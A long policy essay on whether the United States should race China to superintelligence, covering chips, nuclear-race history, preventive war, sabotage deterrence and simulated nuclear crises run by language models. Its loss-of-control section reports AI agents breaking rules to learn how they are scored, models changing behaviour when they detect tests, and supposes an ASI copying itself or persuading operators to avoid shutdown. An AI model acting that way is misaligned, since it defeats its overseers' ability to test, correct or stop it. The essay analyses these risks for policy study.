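In April 2026 Chan put China's top models several months or more behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The table compares the two countries by other measures. The first row uses a combined score on several tests from the company Artificial Analysis, though Xiaomi reported the figure for its own model. The second row comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 and the third from Chan.

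| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model score, September 2026 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | about 46 (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, among the best open-weight models) |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Planned capital spending | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | $53 billion over three years (Alibaba alone) |

Each of these figures can mislead. A gap of 12 points cannot be converted into months, and China may have stronger models whose weights are not public. Companies in both countries can also keep their best systems to themselves. Figures for private investment leave out most state money, such as China's new $138 billion venture capital fund. The last row compares four American companies with Alibaba alone. On average, each American company is spending about nine times as much a year as Alibaba, but some of that goes on buildings and ordinary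 cloud services.

Chinese developers stay close with so much less money partly by making their models more efficient. Many of these models use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, and store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Some developers also use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models this way. Chan agrees that the practice is serious, but thinks it can improve a model only so far and points to original techniques that Chinese researchers have published.

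The committee's view is hard to reconcile with the fear that China is about to take the lead. A developer that depends on answers from American models can follow closely, but it would have nobody to copy once it was ahead. If the committee is right, an American sprint would also give Chinese developers better answers to learn from.

Chips are China's main constraint. Chinese manufacturers supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. But market share doesn't measure computing power, because Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. China's chipmakers also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but it is probably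 years from commercial use.

Official figures miss the chips that China obtains indirectly. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News, and in November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. If the figure is right, the chips are worth about 1.5 per cent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. That many chips could greatly help an army run existing models, but they would be too few for a race to AGI.

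### Russia

To get AGI soon, Russia would probably have to steal it or obtain it from China. None of the leading models of 2026 is Russian, and sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy advanced chips. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This is probably the most quoted sentence in the debate, and it sounds like a description of a race. Russia adopted a national AI strategy two years later, and at the end of 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, which develops one of the country's main language models, to work with China on AI. Russia's military AI work has gone into things it can use in Ukraine, such as guidance for its drones.

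### How a belief in a race can create one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if belief in a race spreads. This would be a security dilemma, and Washington might then take the Chinese programme it had provoked as proof that it had been right about the race.

Something like this has already happened with chips. China already had ambitious plans for the industry in 2014, but Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then in 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated the effort. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach could also set off a conflict between the two countries.

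The history of nuclear weapons provides two older cases. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The German army started a uranium project, but in early 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. The Americans, who did not know this, began the Manhattan Project in earnest that summer. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 an Allied team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten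 weeks after Germany surrendered.

Given what Roosevelt's advisers knew in 1939, they were right to take the danger seriously. But the project continued after the reason for it had gone, and it helped start a race with the Soviet Union. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign of secret work on a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, though it might well have built one without the clue that American secrecy gave it.

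American fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. In August 1958 American intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence was using satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now think only about four were operational.

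The United States actually had more missiles than the Soviet Union, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans. The Soviet Union overtook it around 1970, and the arms agreement of 1972 froze the two forces at about 1,600 Soviet launchers and 1,054 American ones. The false belief in a Soviet lead was one cause of the buildup. The Soviet Union also wanted to make up for its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, and both countries' armed forces wanted more missiles. Still, the Americans ended up facing three times as many missiles as in the estimate that had frightened them.

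One could object that these cases were chosen because the threat turned out to be exaggerated. Intelligence services also underestimate threats. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the Soviets would most likely get one in mid-1953.

### What if China changes its mind?

The best argument for not relying on China's present aims is that they could change quickly, while a country that had let its AI industry decline would need years to rebuild it. The case made in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) doesn't depend on whether China is racing to AGI. *2028* argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough to help authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and even alter the balance of power, and that time to prevent this is limited. Anthropic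 sells AI and would benefit from some of the policies it recommends, but the danger would exist even if China reached such systems by following the leader rather than racing.

This is a good reason to preserve a lead, but how fast the leader has to move depends on how much warning it would get. Suppose American companies stop improving their models and China, nine months behind, secretly decides to race. If American intelligence agencies find out after three months and the companies need another four to get back to full speed, they restart two months before China catches up. If the agencies take six months to find out, the companies restart a month too late. The United States can therefore hold back without losing its lead as long as China's lag is longer than the time needed to notice a change and respond to it. If the lag is only a few months, the agencies would have to notice quickly,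 and an intelligence explosion could make even a month's delay very damaging.

The words "whatever we do" remain the weakest part of the premise. The United States has not held back for long enough to show how China would respond. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 may provide some evidence. For now, the chip programme suggests that Beijing would have pursued much of its current work anyway, and that American pressure has sped it up.

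## Could the race start the war it is meant to prevent?

A race to ASI could start a war if one nuclear power believed that another was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Advocates of racing say that no country could resist a state with ASI. If officials in Beijing or Moscow believe this, they have a reason to attack an American project while they still can.

### Why attack before ASI is finished?

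A nuclear power can usually tolerate a rival's new weapons because it could still retaliate with its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state about to lose that ability would have to attack before its rival finished building ASI. After that, an attack would be hopeless unless the weaker state could still deter its rival. In that case the attack would be unnecessary, because the ASI would not have given the rival a decisive military advantage.

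A full nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman consider a limited attack. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would only need to do enough damage to cancel the American lead, and it could hope that the United States would limit its response because it also wants to avoid nuclear war. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first does not rule out cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman think these milder options might make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.

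Whether the gamble makes sense depends on what the attacker believes about ASI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 50 per cent chance of ending up at its rival's mercy if it does nothing. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project for good, and the government thinks nuclear war would be exactly as bad as subjection. Let *e* be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Attacking ends in disaster if that happens, or if the attack fails and the rival then dominates, which has a probability of

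*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.4 × 0.5.

This is below 50 per cent as long as *e* is below 37.5 per cent, so the government could accept a very high risk of nuclear war. If it put the chance of subjection at only 10 per cent, it should attack only if *e* was below about 6 per cent. American officials who say that ASI will settle everything are pushing their rivals towards the first calculation.

### Could a state race without provoking an attack?

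Katzke and Futerman think a race would carry a significant risk of great-power war unless the rival did not know what artificial superintelligence could do, the project stayed secret, or the rival expected to win.

An unaware rival would not attack, but it would not be racing either, so the main reason for an American race would disappear. An advocate could answer that the United States should use the time to get far ahead, which has some appeal if Beijing is not yet pursuing AGI. But this would work only until Chinese officials read the American commission reports and essays that explain why ASI would be decisive.

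Secrecy would be hard to maintain. A rival could detect the project by watching its energy use, construction sites, supply chains and researchers, much as Georgy Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from the absence of fission papers in physics journals. A breakthrough in software would be easier to hide, but a rival that knew this might suspect one that had not happened. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

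Espionage makes the problem worse. If foreign spies can steal the research, the rival keeps pace and the expensive American project gains little. If they cannot, the rival has no easy way to catch up and therefore has more reason to attack. A poorly guarded project might be safer from bombing, but it would also be less likely to win the race.

A rival that expected to win the race would have little reason to risk war. But it could be that confident only if the race were close, and then the United States could not count on winning. The United States would also lose the spare months for safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped a healthy lead would provide.

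The leading state could also promise not to use AGI to dominate others. According to *Against racing to AGI*, preventive war is particularly plausible if a state cannot or will not make such a promise credible. Other states would find the promise hard to believe, since a state with a decisive military advantage could break it without being punished.

### Why states might still hold back

Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. During a border conflict with China in 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an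 attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States joined it in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, no nuclear power has bombed another's nuclear weapons programme.

There are good reasons for this restraint, and most of them apply to AI. Leaders would have to be confident that the rival was close to ASI, that ASI would be decisive, and that an attack would stop it. Specialists disagree about the first two. An attack might gain only a little time, since bombs do not destroy what researchers know or their copies of a model. Iraq responded to the Israeli attack by expanding its secret weapons programme. Rather than attack, a government could steal the rival's model, spend more on its own,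 or hide its missiles better.

But the precedents may not hold for the ASI that advocates of racing describe. The Soviet bomb ended an American monopoly but did not leave the United States defenceless. A state that expected to lose its independence for good would have more to gain from an attack than the United States had in 1949. The nuclear precedents are also a weaker guide to covert attacks, such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Open strikes on American or Chinese data centres seem unlikely unless leaders become convinced that ASI is both near and decisive, but leaders could order secret sabotage while much less sure of either.

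### What happened when people acted out the race

Katzke and Futerman support their argument with a war game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team describes up to two actions in its own words and decides which AI technologies to research, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

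Players often formed national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying the most advanced AI in the game. Without an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, the losing bloc may see the deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. Teams stole model weights or research secrets in many games. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and teams often deceived one another after making them. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong incentives to compete.

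Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which also makes the case for attack look weaker. If that happened in reality, neither side would have the monopoly that a preventive attack is meant to stop.

The game is better evidence of how people respond to the argument than of how governments would behave. The three facilitators helped to design it, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper from their own recollections, with standard written records of only 17 games. One aim of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Participants came largely through networks of people interested in those risks, and five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, which probably made the moves more realistic, but players who start a war in a game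 do not suffer its consequences.

The experience made the facilitators much more worried about war, and more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the expectation of such attacks could keep the peace. Under MAIM, a government would not start a project that it expected others to wreck. A rival could respond in steps:

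1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what an AI developer is doing, for example by hacking its staff's phones or workplace messages.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt training data, tamper with model weights or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The rival deletes code, or disables the cooling system of a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
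4. **Physical strikes.** The rival attacks data centres or their power plants with weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centres at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that the target could not defend itself well. An above-ground data centre cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying it deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

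States would still have to maintain the standoff. Each side should make clear which actions it considers more serious than others, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could distinguish a bid for ASI from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They intend the standoff to last only until states have better ways to check on one another.

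### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the comparison is weak, partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project could become dangerous gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs without people. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads a growing share of the company's research, so there may be no obvious day on which research without people begins. A rival therefore risks either attacking what may be an ordinary company or waiting until it is too late.

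Hendrycks and colleagues class setting thresholds and monitoring rivals as "wicked" problems, which have no permanent solution, and they offer inspections as part of the answer. They also present MAIM as a way to stabilise the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations, but states would have to negotiate much of a treaty to agree on what to inspect and which projects to forbid.

Covert sabotage also makes a poor threat. To deter a government, a rival has to convince its leaders that it can disrupt their project. But revealing how would let them fix the flaw, and if the rival stays silent, they may think the project is safe. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that credible threats are especially difficult to make when attacks are limited or deniable.

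Hendrycks and colleagues regard the unpredictability of training as useful cover for sabotage. But in a crisis, it could also lead engineers to blame a foreign power for a run that failed because of an ordinary bug. They propose that both sides agree on a ladder of escalation, but this would help only if the victim could tell that it had been attacked and by whom.

It is also uncertain how long sabotage would delay a project, because a developer with backup copies could restart a damaged training run. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, needs to succeed only once to make an attack pointless. If the developer did restart, the attacker could strike again or move to a more serious kind of attack, as the list of steps allows. Each escalation would bring the two countries closer to the war they want to avoid, and the target might strike back.

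States are also strongly tempted to break the standoff. Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects: make them likely to fail, threaten to punish attackers, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive. His measures for making attacks fail are hardening facilities, concealing them and making them easier to restore. Any security adviser would recommend these precautions, but they would undermine MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable.

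MAIM is most convincing as a warning against an openly announced crash programme. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a programme would typically end in extreme escalation, and it would at least give rivals an obvious target. The threat seems much less reliable against steady progress at several private companies, which is how the United States is developing AI now.

### Pressure to automate the launch decision

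A race could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody attacked an AI project. Part of this danger comes from AI-enabled weapons, so it also concerns the adoption claim. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that feared losing its command posts within minutes might let software decide whether to launch its missiles. Several nations have pledged to keep this decision under human control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground, and cite the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent.

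Automation may also make a threat more believable. An enemy might doubt that a president would order retaliation that could no longer save anyone, but a machine would launch anyway. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites recent experiments by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible. A government might therefore automate its launch decision to prevent war, and in doing so remove the person who could have recognised a false alarm.

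Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened officials, but they say systems short of ASI could overlook things people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. Payne argued that an AI system designed to treat the opponent as a rational actor might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also manipulate the system, and officials who did not understand its limits might trust it too much.

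Uncertainty about the balance of power adds to the risk. If hackers secretly break into a country's command networks, its leaders may enter a confrontation without knowing they have lost part of their defences. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. Even if AI could never find every submarine, a government that feared all its submarines had been found might launch its missiles early.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

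Payne tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behave as national leaders. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in disputes over territory, resources, alliances or the survival of a regime. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

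Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. The two models moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents that the opponent could not distinguish from deliberate moves.

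The paper's widely quoted figure of 95 per cent is the share of games, 20 out of 21, in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, usually against military targets in the disputed area. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. Neither figure refers to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

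| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one of those accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into a full nuclear attack. Accidents of some kind occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so some tactical strikes may also have been unintended.

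None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and won none of its games against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The result is still worrying for an AI race, because a state that thinks its rival will soon finish ASI also faces a deadline. A test without time pressure might make a model look safer than it would be in such a crisis.

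### Why the games may not predict real use

Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models had instructions to play leaders with particular characters, one of them unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so the models had a goal to pursue, but they faced no real destruction. A model may have treated nuclear weapons like a strong piece in a board game. Twenty-one games are also too few to give reliable rates, and AI companies have since released newer models.

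Payne did not have human players face the same scenarios, but he cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which found that several models tended to escalate.

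These results are weak evidence about the chance that AI will start a nuclear war, but they matter for a more ordinary use of language models, which armed forces already consult about targets and plans. An officer who asks for options in a crisis could get a list in which a tactical nuclear strike is just one more step and concessions are left out. The officer might reject the list, but a tired officer with little time might not notice what was missing.

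### Would faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that reaching AGI faster could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI, when governments know it may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A shorter wait for AGI would leave less time for similar crises.

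Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could forecast the economic effects of sanctions, a blockade's political effects inside the target country, or how a conflict might spread through allies. If rival governments tested their plans on separate systems but used some of the same assumptions and formats, they might reach similar forecasts of each move's consequences. They could then avoid a step that both expected to end badly without needing to trust each other's intentions.

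Her argument depends on transparency as well as speed. Governments would have to see enough of one another's progress, through published test results, developers' computing power, or data centres' electricity use. She admits that a state which disclosed its progress while its rival kept quiet could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. Advocates of racing want secrecy too. Aschenbrenner's plan to guard AI research like military secrets would speed up development while making it harder for others to follow, nearly the opposite of what she recommends.

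Speed could also make each year more dangerous. In an invented example, a 1 per cent annual risk of war over an uncertain period of ten years gives a total risk of about 10 per cent. Shortening the period to two years lowers the total risk only if the annual risk stays below about 5 per cent. A faster race could easily raise the annual risk, because a rival would have less time to copy the leader or protect its missiles. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Kreps may be right that a short, open race would be safer than a long, secret one, but most advocates propose a race that is short and secret.

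## Could the state that builds it keep control of it?

A state could avoid war, win the race and still lose control of what it had built. Nobody can say how likely that is, because no ASI exists to test. But those who argue for racing assume that the system will be strong enough to defeat every army, including its owner's, and that progress will be so fast that there is little time to make it safe. Those are the conditions under which control would be hardest.

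### How an AI could end up with the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains that training repeatedly adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, in a network until it scores well on some task. Developers mostly cannot work out from these numbers why the resulting system does what it does.

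One danger is that the score rewards something the developers did not want. Rendall and colleagues compare such a system to the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, which carries water as ordered and floods the house. A program rewarded for each enemy missile launcher it reported might learn to report launchers that did not exist.

Even if the score is right, the system can learn a different goal that earns the same score. Trainers see what a system does but not why. Suppose a system learns in war games to keep its own side's command network running. It may have learnt to protect its side, or only to keep the network running. Its trainers might not discover which until a commander ordered it to shut the network down.

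Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake, since a system could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal it had. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to arrive at the values that people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this, and that an AI might recognise those values without acting on them. An AI also doesn't need to be conscious to plan well and do harm.

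### Why many goals give it a reason to seek power

Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to seek all three, even if it neither fears death nor dislikes people. Rendall and colleagues compare this to realist theories of international relations, in which states seek power because it protects everything else they care about. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill stands where someone plans to build a hydroelectric dam.

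An ASI might be hard to switch off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself over the internet, persuade its operators to leave it running, or offer its services to a foreign government. An arms race would make that offer more likely to succeed, because a losing rival would badly want the help. People who suspected such plans would try to shut the system down early, and a system that expected this would have a reason to act first, which would put the two sides in a security dilemma of their own.

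The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a system will seek power because power would be useful to it. A system might have modest goals that require little power, or developers might succeed in training it to accept correction. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is uncertain whether an ASI's goals would conflict with human ones.

### What AI systems have done so far

Current AI systems already break their developers' rules, sometimes knowingly, when doing so helps them earn a reward. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2026 security incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules.

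Tests have also become harder to trust, because frontier models can often detect them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra and a 2025 paper by Bronson Schoen and others.

This evidence supports the first half of the argument better than the second. It shows that training can produce systems that go well outside their instructions to succeed at a task, but not that any system has sought lasting power or that people have been unable to stop one. A sceptic could add that engineers learn from failures, as aircraft designers did, but they can learn only from failures they notice and survive. They will notice fewer if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

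Specialists disagree about how likely a real loss of control is. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises talk of AGI for sounding like a religious prophecy of the end times. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI might still fail to get much power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

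This disagreement does little to support the case for racing. An advocate who dismisses loss of control as too speculative is relying on another speculation, that a rival's ASI would end the country's independence. Both scenarios depend on ASI being immensely powerful, and it would be odd to assume that only a rival's ASI would have that power.

### A weapon stronger than its owner

Katzke and Futerman base their argument about control on the point that no army could stop an ASI able to defeat every army. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who expects ASI to give a decisive military advantage should rate that risk much higher than someone who doesn't.

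If an ASI could give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would do more harm, because it could overpower the state that built it. They think loss of control would also be more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, partly because the first ASI would have to beat rival AI systems too. Methods that controlled last month's system might then fail on this month's, and researchers would have hardly any time to invent new ones. An ASI would also act on its own, whereas nuclear weapons need people to operate them, and much of its military value would come from that autonomy.

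This argument applies in full only to a system that plans and acts for itself, which is the kind that advocates of racing to ASI usually have in mind. A state might instead gain a decisive advantage from a collection of narrower tools, such as better submarine detection and much cheaper interceptors, with people still making the plans. An error in one of those tools could be disastrous, but the tools would not have aims of their own.

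Tegmark (2024) put the objection most bluntly in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling an AGI race "a suicide race". He was responding to the US-China commission's proposal as president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He expected AGI to set off an intelligence explosion, and thought that competitors would have every incentive to hand decisions to the AI without having had an opportunity to solve the control problem. The month before, he had written in his essay *The Hopium Wars* that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States raced China to AGI.

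Tegmark overstates his case. He claims that the leading experts agree there is no way to control such a system, and he calls the loss of control almost inevitable, though many specialists think it avoidable. He also accuses the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Neglect seems a fairer charge, since Dean Ball found that the commission's report barely discussed AGI. But Tegmark's conclusion would hold even if loss of control were much less likely than he claims, because few governments would knowingly accept even a modest chance of destroying their own country.

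Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI" that strengthens its defence as well as its industry and science, which is close to the adoption claim. Aguirre distinguishes such tools from AGI, which combines high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these or has it only to a limited degree. For example, a program that recognises tanks lacks generality, and a general adviser that waits for orders lacks autonomy. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because armed forces want AI agents for battle management and each increase in autonomy makes those agents faster.

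### Armed forces want weapons that work

Advocates of military AI can reply that commanders don't want weapons that disobey orders. Armed forces test equipment before they buy it, train people to use it and reject much of what companies offer them. They may have stronger reasons to insist on reliability than a company whose chatbot's failures only annoy customers.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, is less confident. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he draws on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks to predict that the American national security establishment will several times "lose control of what it creates". He expects complex, opaque new technologies to cause accidents, interact in unplanned ways and attract sabotage. Military superiority does not prevent this, because deterrence discourages attacks but not mistakes. Rivals also copy new weapons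 quickly and may take less care with them. Danzig thinks that keeping a person "in the loop" helps little and will help less over time.

He recommends designing systems to do less harm when they fail, planning for accidents, and helping opponents control their own technology, because a computer virus or an AI system that escapes in one country may harm another.

Danzig's warning covers more than an AI takeover. It also applies to AI-enabled weapons, where it is a reason to adopt them carefully, with backups and a way to return to the older system. That advice is of little use for an ASI, which the older system could not resist.

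Military testing works best on faults that appear during the test. It would work much less well on a system that recognised it was being tested, or that behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to misbehave. Armed forces also relax their standards when they fear falling behind. Pete Hegseth's rule, for example, puts speed ahead of alignment, even though his department is supposed to demand reliability.

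### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

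A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. People who say coming second would end their country's independence are setting *e* close to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

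The higher *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference between the best and worst possible teams. If *µ* is 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its chance of winning with an AI that works to nearly 54 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5.

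At that point each team has a 25 per cent chance of success. If one team cut its safety further, to 0.4, its chance would fall to 23.8 per cent, and if it went back up to 0.6, to 24.3 per cent. Neither can gain by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The race now ends in disaster half the time, although each team is as likely to win as when both were completely safe.

The general results depend on what the teams know. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability, *Δ* is its lead over the second team, and *k* is *en* − *e* + 1. Safety cannot go above 1.

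| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/((*n* + 1)*e*) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*eµ*ⁿ) |

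The next table starts from the two-team example and changes one number at a time.

| Race | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
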